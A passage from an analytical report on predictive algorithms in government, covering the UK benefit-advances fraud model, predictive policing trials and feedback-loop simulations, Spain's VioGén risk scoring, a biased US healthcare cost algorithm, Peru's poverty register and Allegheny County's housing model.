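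Since May 2022 a predictive model has scored requests for advances. Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay. The caseworker does not see the score or know that the model picked the case. Caseworkers also receive some requests that the model rated low-risk. This guards against the feedback loop in the invented agency, whose model learned from cases it had picked.

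It is less clear what the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) trained its Universal Credit advances model to predict. Coston (2026), relying on press reports, writes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that DWP used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud, whether or not the claimant intended it. DWP's official public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the target only as the outcomes of past advances and withholds most details of the data. When DWP checks the model, it counts a flag as correct if a caseworker refuses the advance, even if the caseworker wrongly refused an honest claimant.

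Campaigners obtained DWP's first fairness analysis, dated February 2024, under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP itself published the next analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, the department calculated how often the model flagged a request and how often a flag ended in refusal. It divided each rate by a comparison group's rate, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

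| Group | Compared with | Rate of flags | Rate at which flags ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model clearly performed badly for people aged 55 to 65. It flagged them 2.8 times as often as the comparison group, and those flags were much less often right, so the share of their requests flagged wrongly must have been more than 2.8 times as high. The result for nationality is debatable. Flags on foreign nationals ended in refusal about as often as flags on UK nationals, so the model may have been reflecting a real difference in risk. Still, honest foreign claimants were more than twice as likely to face extra checks. DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce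 both disparities.

The IMA, Britain's monitor of European citizens' rights, also looked into nationality. It closed its inquiry after receiving assurances in classified discussions that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). This is consistent with the disparity, because other inputs may differ between foreign and UK nationals.

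DWP could test its model for bias by age, but not by the other eight characteristics that British equality law protects. It had asked claimants about some of these in an optional questionnaire, but too few of those the model flagged had answered. The department had enough data to run the model but too little to check whether it treated disabled people or ethnic minorities fairly.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine learning had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it included none of the figures. This is consistent with what DWP has published, because the advances model sends requests to a caseworker for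 review, but it depends on the words "directly" and "investigation".

Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a test of a model that selects existing claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff ask claimants for documents and interview them. Until then, DWP had used simple rules and random selection to pick cases. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Reviewers who suspect fraud pass the case to investigators, so the model could indirectly lead to investigations.

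### Testing the case for these systems

According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the UK Department for Work and Pensions overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of its benefit spending. The rate for Universal Credit was 9.7%, and the main causes were undeclared earnings (mostly from self-employment), partners and savings.

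DWP has tried to build models for these three problems since 2022–23, which suggests that it was aiming at need. By October 2025 none of the three was in service. The only model in service, which covers advances, had saved an estimated £4.4 million in three years. That is less than a two-thousandth of a single year's overpayments, and DWP cannot say what the model cost. The availability of data may help to explain why only the advances model reached service. A caseworker approves or refuses an advance within days, so every request soon produces an outcome to learn from, whereas an undeclared partner is difficult to confirm at all. The selection claim therefore fits which models reached service better than it fits which ones DWP tried to build.

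Case reviews have recovered more but cost more. The National Audit Office put their savings at £581 million by March 2025 and their cost at £358 million, a return of about 1.6 to 1. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gave expected savings of over £1 billion for the same period, which would make the return nearly 3 to 1. Reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they examined in 2024–25. A random sample for DWP's annual statistics found errors in 24%. That sample counted errors as small as 10p, whereas reviewers looked for large ones, so it is unclear how much better the selection rules are than random selection.

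It is reasonable to argue that detection deters fraud, though there is little direct evidence that it does. Universal Credit overpayments fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in a year, but DWP had also brought back controls it suspended during the pandemic, and nobody has separated the effect of those controls from that of fear of detection. For advances, DWP itself believes its wider improvements to controls prevented far more fraud than the model caught.

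The best argument for targeting may be that it spares honest people. DWP estimates that the advances model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud. Legitimate claimants whom it flagged waited a median of one extra day, whereas the old rule had sent everyone to an interview. HMRC made the same argument for using travel data, since the alternative was to ask every family to reconfirm its claim. If reconfirming took each of 6.9 million families 10 minutes, the total would be over a million hours. The 14,156 people whom HMRC cleared would each have had to spend more than 80 hours to match that. But the comparison leaves out the weeks without money, which fell on those 14,156 people rather than on every family.

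Targeted checks do not always replace universal ones. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions found through case reviews that many claimants fail to report changes in their circumstances, so it is introducing a regular redeclaration for Universal Credit, which it expects to save about £1 billion over five years.

Reviews can also harm claimants in ways that the savings estimates do not measure. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (December 2026) reported one claimant's account of being reviewed repeatedly even though DWP knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. A single account cannot show how common such cases are. But DWP judges the programme mainly by estimated savings, meaning past overpayments found and future ones prevented. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* notes that a claim selected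 for review may turn out to be underpaid. Finding an underpayment adds nothing to the savings total, although DWP has as much duty to pay people in full as to recover overpayments.

### Money that people do not claim

The consultancy Policy in Practice estimated in 2025 that people in Britain miss out on about £24 billion a year in benefits and other help, including discounts on household bills. That is roughly two and a half times what DWP overpays, though the two figures were estimated using very different methods. The government has run campaigns to persuade pensioners to claim Pension Credit, a top-up for those on low incomes, but it has committed far more to tackling fraud and error, with £6.7 billion of dedicated funding for the nine years to 2028–29.

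The Treasury awarded that money because it expected the money to reduce benefit spending, and official forecasts already include the savings. A campaign that reached every eligible pensioner would raise spending, so it cannot pay for itself that way. The invented agency's finance director faced the same incentive.

The comparison with tax complicates the view that governments simply prefer to pursue the poor. HMRC estimated that it failed to collect £46.8 billion of the tax due in 2023–24, about five times DWP's overpayments in 2024–25. The 2024 Budget promised HMRC 5,000 more compliance staff, while DWP's answer to Parliament cited up to 3,000 more for its counter-fraud teams. Relative to the money lost, benefits got about three times as many new posts as tax did. But HMRC already had a far larger compliance workforce, and evasion accounts for only part of the missing tax, some of which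 reflects honest mistakes.

A shortage of data only partly explains why governments put more effort into finding overpayments than into finding people who miss out on benefits. Records on people who have never applied for anything may not exist or may be out of reach. But many others who miss out already receive some form of help, and some councils search their own benefit records for pensioners who have not claimed Pension Credit. For these people, the same income records would support both tasks, so the effect of each task on the budget better explains the difference in effort.

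## Policing: evidence from simulations and field trials

Police forces have no complete record of crime to check a forecast against, whereas benefits agencies can often check a flagged claim against payslips. Researchers have therefore relied on field trials and on simulations that use an outside estimate of how much crime happens. Most of the trials date from 2011 to 2013, when crime forecasting was new and popular. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* cites a 2014 survey of US police departments in which 38% said they already used crime forecasting and 70% expected to adopt it within two to five years.

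### What a crime forecast learns from

Place-based crime prediction divides a city into small squares and ranks them by how likely a crime is in the next shift. The best-known product was PredPol, which a group of California academics developed. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe its method, which borrows from models of earthquakes. The expected rate of crime in square n at time t is

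λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μₙ reflects how much crime the square had over the past year. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. Each one immediately raises the expected rate, like a tremor that makes aftershocks more likely, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off. A square can therefore rank high because it had many burglaries over the past year or because it had one last night.

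The model needs only the type, time and place of past crimes from police records. These records include only crimes that a resident reported or an officer came across. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, argue that such software is therefore "predicting future policing, not future crime".

Developers have mostly modelled burglary, car theft and theft from cars. These made up 55% of reported crime in the Los Angeles trial described below. Victims often report them because an insurer requires it, and each has an address and an approximate time. Police also record many drug offences, but mainly where officers go looking for them.

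The Office for National Statistics estimated that people in England and Wales experienced about 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, more than two-fifths of the crime its survey counts. Yet crime maps seldom cover fraud, and victims report only a small share of it. Workplace offences such as unpaid wages usually go to labour inspectors, so they hardly appear in police records. Much domestic violence also goes unreported.

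Data is only part of the reason, though. Patrols can deter burglars, but they do nothing about a fraudster in another country or an employer who withholds pay. Police forces that already had patrols could therefore use a map of burglaries, but a map of fraud would have been of little use to them even with perfect records.

A 2017 parody of police software shows that missing records can't be the whole explanation. *White Collar Crime Risk Zones*, a map published by the magazine *The New Inquiry*, used a model trained on violations recorded by the US financial industry's regulator. It marked financial districts such as Lower Manhattan as high-risk areas. The map satirised whom the police watch, and nobody tested whether it could prevent an offence, but it drew on existing records that police forces had not used.

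### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac studied what would happen if police used PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime. They chose drugs because health surveys estimate drug use without relying on the police. They built a synthetic population that matched the make-up of Oakland, California, and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

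The estimated drug users were spread fairly evenly, following population density. But in police records from 2010, two areas with largely non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011 to see which squares it would have picked. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. The algorithm had no data on race, but its predictions reflected where the police had been.

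That first run assumed that sending more officers to a square would not change how much crime they recorded there. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded in each targeted square and fed the extra records back into the algorithm. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other squares then grew over the year.

The estimate of drug use places drug crimes where users live, but some people buy or use drugs elsewhere. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum's answers to critics published by the human rights research group HRDAG, responds that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors in private homes or at social events. It adds that the second run does not depend on the estimate, because extra records from targeted squares would distort even data that was representative at the start.

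Oakland's police had turned PredPol down, so the simulated policing never took place. PredPol also did not forecast drug crime. The simulation shows what the method would do with records that depend heavily on where officers go, but it does not show how much burglary records depend on that.

### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically why the loop arises. In their model, crime records are balls in an urn, red for one district and black for another. Each day someone draws a ball and the police go to the district of that colour. If they find a crime, they put the ball back with another of the same colour. So the more records a district has, the more often police go there and the more records they add.

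If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of police visits eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting records and on luck. If district A starts with 60 records and district B with 40, A's long-run share follows a bell-shaped distribution centred on 60%, and in about 95% of cases it falls between roughly 50% and 70%. Police never learn from further patrols that the two crime rates are equal.

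In an invented example that uses averages instead of random outcomes, the police make 100 patrols a month across districts A and B, and each patrol has a 20% chance of finding a crime in either district. In the first month, A gets 60 patrols, which find 12 crimes, and B gets 40, which find 8. This raises A's recorded crimes from 60 to 72 and B's from 40 to 48, so A still has 60% of the total. A commander looking at these figures would conclude that the forecast had been right. The table shows the results after ten months under this rule and three others.

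| How the police send patrols and count crimes | A's records | B's records | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow records, and only patrols find crimes | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| All patrols go to the district with more records | 260 | 40 | 87% |
| Patrols follow records, and residents of each district also report 10 crimes a month | 273 | 227 | 55% |
| Patrols follow records, and the police correct new records for patrols | 109 | 89 | 55% |

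The correct share is 50%. The result is far worse when all patrols go to the top-ranked district, which is closer to how a list of the 20 riskiest squares works.

The feedback loop is stronger when districts have different crime rates. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, and nobody else reports any, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. They also ran the urn model with the Oakland data for the city's two most heavily recorded areas. Based on estimated drug crime, the area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model converged on sending it all of them.

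The correction in the last row of the table comes from the same paper. The police keep each newly discovered crime with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the first month they would keep 40% of A's 12 crimes and 60% of B's 8, which is 4.8 each. Because both districts now add the same number of records, the early imbalance fades. A force can do this by filtering what goes into the software, without access to its internal workings, but it needs an accurate log of where its officers went.

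### The developers' reply

PredPol's developers replied that the simulations used the wrong kind of data. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler point out that place-based software mostly relies on crimes that victims report, such as burglary. They say any feedback loop would send police back to places where people are asking for help.

The urn model partly supports them. When residents' reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper sends about 60% of patrols to Oakland's busier area. The correct share is 56.7%, so the error is small compared with sending all patrols there. But the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the same rate. In the invented example, if residents of B reported 5 crimes a month and those of A reported 10, A's share would settle at two-thirds even though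 crime was equal. HRDAG objects more generally that trust in the police varies between neighbourhoods and affects who calls them.

Brantingham and colleagues also tested for bias using arrests during the Los Angeles trial. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the software's map and days when they used an analyst's. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the marked squares on software days, but those squares also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

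This test is better evidence than the simulations of what happened in Los Angeles, but it is narrow. It had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. It also compared one way of directing patrols with another, so it could not detect a bias that both shared. The paper acknowledges this, and says that pessimism may be justified for software that predicts offences police find at their own discretion. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a financial interest in the result.

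The developers, Mohler and colleagues, suggested in 2015 that future models include patrol times and locations to account for the effect of police on crime. Without that data, the software cannot distinguish a square where patrols have deterred burglars from one that was always safe.

### Four trials and what they counted

| Trial | What researchers compared | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
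| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | The software's map or an analyst's, chosen at random each day in three police divisions | 7.4% less crime at average patrol time with the software's map, no clear effect with the analyst's | Fewer recorded burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars |
| Kent, England, 2013 | Forecasts by the software and an analyst for the same 58 days, with no patrols sent | The software's squares contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes in two divisions, the analyst's 6.8% and 4.0% | Recorded crimes inside the marked squares |
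| Shreveport, Louisiana, 2012 | Three districts with forecast maps and three with maps of recent crime | No detectable difference | Fewer recorded property crimes |
| Chicago, 2013 | 426 people on a risk list and similar people who were not on it | No change in the risk of being shot or killed, more arrests for shootings | Less gun violence among the people listed and in the city |

The Los Angeles trial had the most favourable result. Each day an analyst and the software separately marked 150-metre squares, 20 for each shift, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map, and were told to spend spare time in the squares and use their own judgement there. Mohler and colleagues calculated that patrols using the software's map prevented 4.3 crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58.

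But the 7.4% comes from comparing days when officers spent many minutes in the squares with days when they spent few, not software days with analyst days. Those minutes were not assigned at random, since officers went to the squares between emergency calls. A day with a lot of crime would leave them less time, which could produce the same pattern even if the patrols achieved nothing. The same problem affected the analyst days. The estimated effect on those days was about half as large, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its margin of error. Brantingham and colleagues later acknowledged that the data could not show that the software had cut crime by more than the analysts had.

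Police recorded nearly as many of the targeted crimes on days with the software as on days with the analyst. The Foothill division had 346 on 62 days with the software and 347 on 62 days with the analyst. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. With numbers this small, an effect of a few crimes a week could easily go undetected, so the trial doesn't show that the software failed.

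The evidence on accuracy is better. In the part of the trial that tested forecasts without patrols, 4.7% of crimes in one Los Angeles division fell in the squares the software chose, compared with 2.1% in those the analyst chose. The software had a similar advantage in the Kent trial, although the analyst there used a different method, concentrating on the homes and workplaces of known repeat offenders. The Kent trial did not test whether more accurate forecasts reduced crime.

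In Shreveport, police analysts built their own model from past property crime, calls about disorder and juvenile arrests. The model marked 400-foot-wide blocks where a property crime was more likely in the next month. Districts with and without the forecast both had money for overtime patrols, so the trial tested the value of the forecast alone. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) found no statistical evidence of a benefit. The trial had only six districts, few crimes a month in each, and commanders who did not follow the plan, so it could have detected only a large effect.

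One of the two commands with forecast maps recorded 35% less property crime than its comparison districts over the first four months. Its officers stopped people for minor violations in the marked blocks, checked for warrants and asked for information about burglaries. They also worked far more hours than the other command. The reduction disappeared as the hours fell, which suggests that it came from the policing rather than the map. RAND also noticed that the forecasts barely changed from month to month. A forecast that keeps marking the same blocks adds little to a map of past crime.

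Early adopters had reported larger gains. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, after Atlanta's police tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8% and 9% there while it rose in other zones. Atlanta then expanded the software across the city. Figures like these can't separate the software's effect from other changes in the two zones that year.

### Chicago's list of people

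Chicago's Strategic Subjects List named the people whom a model rated most likely to shoot someone or be shot. The model relied on co-arrest networks, which link people whom police have arrested together. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) compared the 426 people on the first version of the list with similar people who were not on it, and checked whether the city's homicide trend changed after the list appeared.

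Central command sent the list to district commanders and let them decide how to use it. Police visited some of the people on it. Lum and Isaac describe a police commander visiting Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing further crimes. Listed people were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suggest that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

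That use fits the substitution claim better than anything in the place-based trials. The list was meant to prevent shootings, including shootings of the people on it, but in practice it seems to have helped police make arrests. An arrest for a shooting can serve public safety, but arrests that began with the list would also appear to confirm its scores, as child removals did in Allegheny County.

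The police later developed further versions. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the department received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work and shut the programme down on 1 November 2019. It also criticises unreliable scores and poor training. According to the Daily Herald, scores appeared in arrest records and helped police choose people for targeted raids, and the department had planned to end the programme when the federal money ran out.

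### Plainfield and the years since

In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu, journalists at the US news outlet The Markup, checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Police had not patrolled any of the predicted locations at the predicted times, so patrols could not have deterred the crimes. Fewer than 100 of the predictions (under 0.5%) matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported.

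Plainfield's low success rate isn't directly comparable with the trials' accuracy figures because it has a different denominator. It is the share of predictions that came true, whereas the 4.7% in Los Angeles is the share of crimes that fell inside the marked squares. By Plainfield's measure, the Los Angeles forecasts were right about 1% of the time, with 46 crimes in up to 4,680 marked squares. Any forecast for an area the size of a city block over one shift will usually be wrong. Whether Plainfield's forecasts were still worth having depends on how they compared with an analyst's or with chance, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

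According to The Markup's data, 75% of Plainfield's public housing stood in areas that the software targeted more than the median area. A police captain told the journalists that officers had rarely if ever used the predictions, so the harm was probably limited to the cost of the subscription.

PredPol, the best-known brand of predictive policing software, had renamed itself Geolitica before it closed at the end of 2023. Los Angeles had dropped the software in 2020, citing the cost. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and sells a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter, so the method is still on the market.

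Crime mapping remains common in Britain. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 UK forces had used place-based prediction or profiling tools and 11 had used tools that assess individuals. Amnesty's count includes fairly simple hotspot maps, which makes the practice look more novel than it is. In August 2025 the British government invited researchers to build a map forecasting where knife crime and other offences are likely, and it hopes to have the map working by 2030. A white paper on police reform in January 2026 put more emphasis on facial recognition and general-purpose AI for paperwork.

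Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places or software that supports a human assessment already based on facts about a crime.

### Spain's system for domestic violence

Police in Spain started from a grave problem and had to create the data. In 2004 parliament passed a law against men's violence towards their partners and former partners. Three years later the interior ministry introduced VioGén, a system that follows the case of each woman who reports such violence and estimates her risk of being attacked again.

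When a woman makes a report, an officer completes a questionnaire of about 35 items on topics such as threats, weapons, the man's jealousy and the woman's own circumstances. A formula weights the answers and assigns a risk level. For most of its life the system had five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The officer can raise the level but not lower it. Police protection depends on the level and ranges from occasional phone calls to a constant guard. Officers repeat the assessment at intervals, which are shorter for women at higher risk.

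The records exist because the police decided to ask, so the outcomes in them are closer to the goal than an arrest count would be. José Luis López-Ossorio and colleagues (2016) followed more than 6,000 new cases. The assessment had given a warning in about 85% of the cases where the man offended again within three months, but also in nearly half of the cases where he did not. If 50 of every 1,000 women were attacked again in that time, the warnings would cover about 43 of them and about 440 women who were not. That may be acceptable if a warning leads to a phone call, but no police force could guard all of these women.

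Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré (2024) of the *New York Times* reported that current or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 such killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low risk score. Lobna Hemid went to the police in Madrid after a beating in 2022. The system rated her risk as low, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

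The scores still appear to distinguish between levels of risk. About 83% of the women with active cases in 2024 had negligible or low scores, compared with 56% of the women in the judicial review. If that distribution was similar in earlier years, women with higher scores were nearly four times as likely to be killed, even though they received more protection. But the figures also show that a low score cannot justify leaving a frightened woman without help. The *New York Times* found that officers accepted the software's score about 95% of the time, so their power to raise it gave little protection against mistakes.

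The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, published an external audit of the system in 2022. It had no access to the ministry's data, so it relied on public figures and interviews. Most of the 31 women it interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Many victims answer it soon after an attack, when they may be too shaken to give a full account, so even data collected specifically for the system can be poor.

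The ministry has changed the system in response to deaths. In 2019 it added a separate scale for the risk of homicide, and in 2025 it removed the "unappreciated" level, so every open case now counts as at least low risk. Killings of women by partners and former partners in Spain fell from around 70 a year in the mid-2000s to around 50 in recent years. Nobody can say how much of the fall is due to VioGén, because the 2004 law also created specialised courts and support services and there is no comparison group.

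The system also misses most of the women who are killed, because about three-quarters of them had never reported the killer to the police. Police cannot find these women by asking better questions at the station. They would need data from places such as clinics, and sharing that data carries risks.

### Did data choose the function?

Police records help explain why the software forecast burglary and car theft, but not why police forces wanted forecasts. Police in Los Angeles, Kent and Chicago already used maps or intelligence to direct officers, and the software was meant to do this better. Federal grants paid for the experiments in Shreveport and Chicago, and Chicago's programme ended when its grant did, although the police still had the arrest records. This is what one would expect if data makes a project possible and its budget determines whether it goes ahead.

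VioGén is harder to explain with the selection claim. Parliament wanted action on a problem that police records covered badly, and the ministry then paid for a way to record it. One case can't show that governments usually do this, especially since the killings of women had become a national political issue in Spain and few neglected functions get that kind of attention. But the case rules out the stronger claim that a shortage of records is enough to keep a function from being automated.

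### Did recorded crime replace public safety?

The evidence that software caused the substitution is weaker. The Los Angeles police already managed patrols by recorded crime, and the analysts with whom the software was compared were placing their squares around the previous week's incidents. The trial kept recorded crime as its measure. None of the three place-based trials measured success by residents' sense of safety or by the number of people police stopped without cause. A department that relied on the results could not have known whether it had reduced car theft but lost residents' trust.

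VioGén's purpose-made records can also miss repeat attacks, because police learn of most of these only when the woman contacts them again. If she stops calling, the records look the same whether she is safe or has given up on the police. Spain's count of killings does not depend on women calling, and those deaths revealed that some victims had been given low risk scores.

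## Deciding who gets help first: evidence from audits and allocation models

Unlike most police forces, hospitals can measure need in a way that does not depend on their own past decisions. A blood test shows how ill a patient is, regardless of how much the hospital has spent on their care. Researchers used such tests to make the clearest measurement yet of a proxy that had replaced a goal.

### Cost in place of illness

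Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, in which dedicated nurses and extra appointments help patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so software is used to rank patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used commercial algorithms.

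The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely have. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th.

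At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatic candidates rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

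The algorithm had no information on race. The gap arose because it was built to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. At the median score, Black and white patients went on to have similar spending, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even a perfect forecast of spending would have ranked them too low for how sick they were. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

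The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients ranked highest when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The second model was somewhat worse at forecasting spending, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost model.

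The manufacturer had reasons to choose cost. Insurance claims record it well, care management is partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted it. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes do not reduce spending overall. The programmes mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and increase spending on primary care. The algorithm predicted cost instead of illness, even though the programme's benefits came from managing illness.

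The audit examined a commercial tool, so it provides little evidence about how governments choose which functions to automate. It is relevant to the substitution claim, and it applies to public bodies to the extent that they rank patients in the same way, as some government agencies do.

The manufacturer confirmed the finding in data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the company and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that take federal money to look for discrimination in such tools and reduce it.

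*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later study of the same case, examines what happens when developers add inputs to a model that predicts a flawed proxy. An added input can improve predictions of the proxy while worsening predictions of the real goal. For example, living near a hospital might raise a patient's spending without making them sicker, so a model that used this information would predict cost more accurately but be worse at predicting need. An agency with extensive records is more exposed to this problem than one with a few well-chosen facts.

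### Peru's register of poor households

Peru's household targeting system, SISFOH, classifies households by poverty to decide who qualifies for social programmes. Few poor households have a recorded income, so the system uses a proxy means test. Analysts use a survey of household spending to find visible attributes that go with low spending, such as a dirt floor or cooking with firewood, and give each a weight. Officials then record only those attributes for all other households. Torres López (2025) explains in *Uncovering algorithmic harm in Peru's pension program* that SISFOH also checks the results of field visits against administrative records.

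Cordella and Gualdi (2026), in *AI public value creation*, studied how this changed the work of government. They start from the management scholar Mark Moore's model, in which public managers have to balance public value, legitimacy and their organisation's capacity to act. They argue that SISFOH altered all three in Peru. Officials came to justify decisions as the result of an objective calculation. Standard categories narrowed public value to what the state could count, and staff who had once used their judgement now applied a classification. They call the result "algorithmic public value lock-in", meaning that one definition of who deserves help becomes part of the infrastructure and is hard to change by democratic means.

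The best-documented harm involves Pensión 65, a state pension for older people in extreme poverty. An investigation supported by the Pulitzer Center found that thousands of people had lost it because of mistakes in the SISFOH register. The state had stopped paying them because their entries had changed, though many were no better off than before. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, nobody had called them or explained.

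In 2020 the government also used SISFOH to allocate emergency pandemic subsidies. A proxy means test uses attributes that describe lasting poverty. These would hardly change in the month a street vendor lost all her income, so the classification probably measured need less accurately in that emergency than in ordinary times.

Lock-in is only partial, because errors in the register have become easier to correct. Until recently, a person who found one usually had to start a procedure at the local municipality, which could take months or years. Under a new directive, any citizen or institution can report altered, incomplete or false data directly to the agency that runs the register. The directive does not change the state's definition of poverty.

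The formula may also limit favouritism, since a local official with more discretion could favour supporters more easily. Peru's finance ministry has long wanted to stop politicians from trading aid for votes. Cordella and Gualdi's case study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the old methods missed fewer poor people. The study gives little support to the claim that governments automate the functions that have data, because the state sends people to collect much of the data.

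### Housing in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which runs the child welfare tool described by Levy and colleagues, also scores homeless people. Its human services department wrote in *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) that in 2017 it began exploring ways to use its administrative data to improve decisions about homelessness. This suggests that the project started with the data, whereas Eticas (2020), the audit group that later examined Spain's VioGén, described the aim as coping with rising demand for housing programmes. Both accounts can be true, because the county had a serious shortage of places and an unusually complete set of linked records.

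Allegheny County had been using the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, which asks people in a crisis whether they have, for example, threatened or tried to harm themselves or others. In August 2020 the county replaced most of these interviews with a model that draws on its data warehouse. The model predicted three events over the next 12 months if the person stayed unhoused: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, and four or more visits to an emergency room. The county's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* calls these events "indicators of harm".

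All three are harmful, but the county could use them because a hospital or jail records them. A woman who sleeps in her car and avoids both would appear to be at low risk. The original model was also poor at predicting homelessness itself, with an AUC of 0.54. AUC is the chance that a random person who later has the outcome scores higher than a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2025 the county added homelessness as a fourth event, which raised the AUC to 0.68. The department's *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), a page it has since updated, gives the following results for people with the top score of 10.

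| Event within a year | AUC | Rate among people who scored 10 | Rate among everyone assessed | Share of all such cases that scored 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 0.71 | 29% | 12% | 26% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 0.66 | 46% | 24% | 21% |
| Jail booking | 0.72 | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Any homelessness | 0.68 | 58% | 32% | 16% |

People with the top score of 10 are roughly twice as likely to experience each event. Yet 84% of the people who went on to be homeless scored below 10, which put them lower on the list. The model could not have caught everyone, because about a tenth of people receive the top score.

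Allegheny County's model is supposed to predict what happens to people without housing, but the county cannot observe that for anyone it houses. If the county simply left those people out, it would train the model mostly on cases that earlier officials had thought less urgent. The county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes an update that uses inverse propensity score weighting, which estimates each person's chance of getting housing and gives extra weight to unhoused people who closely resemble those who got it. This method fails if staff chose whom to house based on impressions they never recorded.

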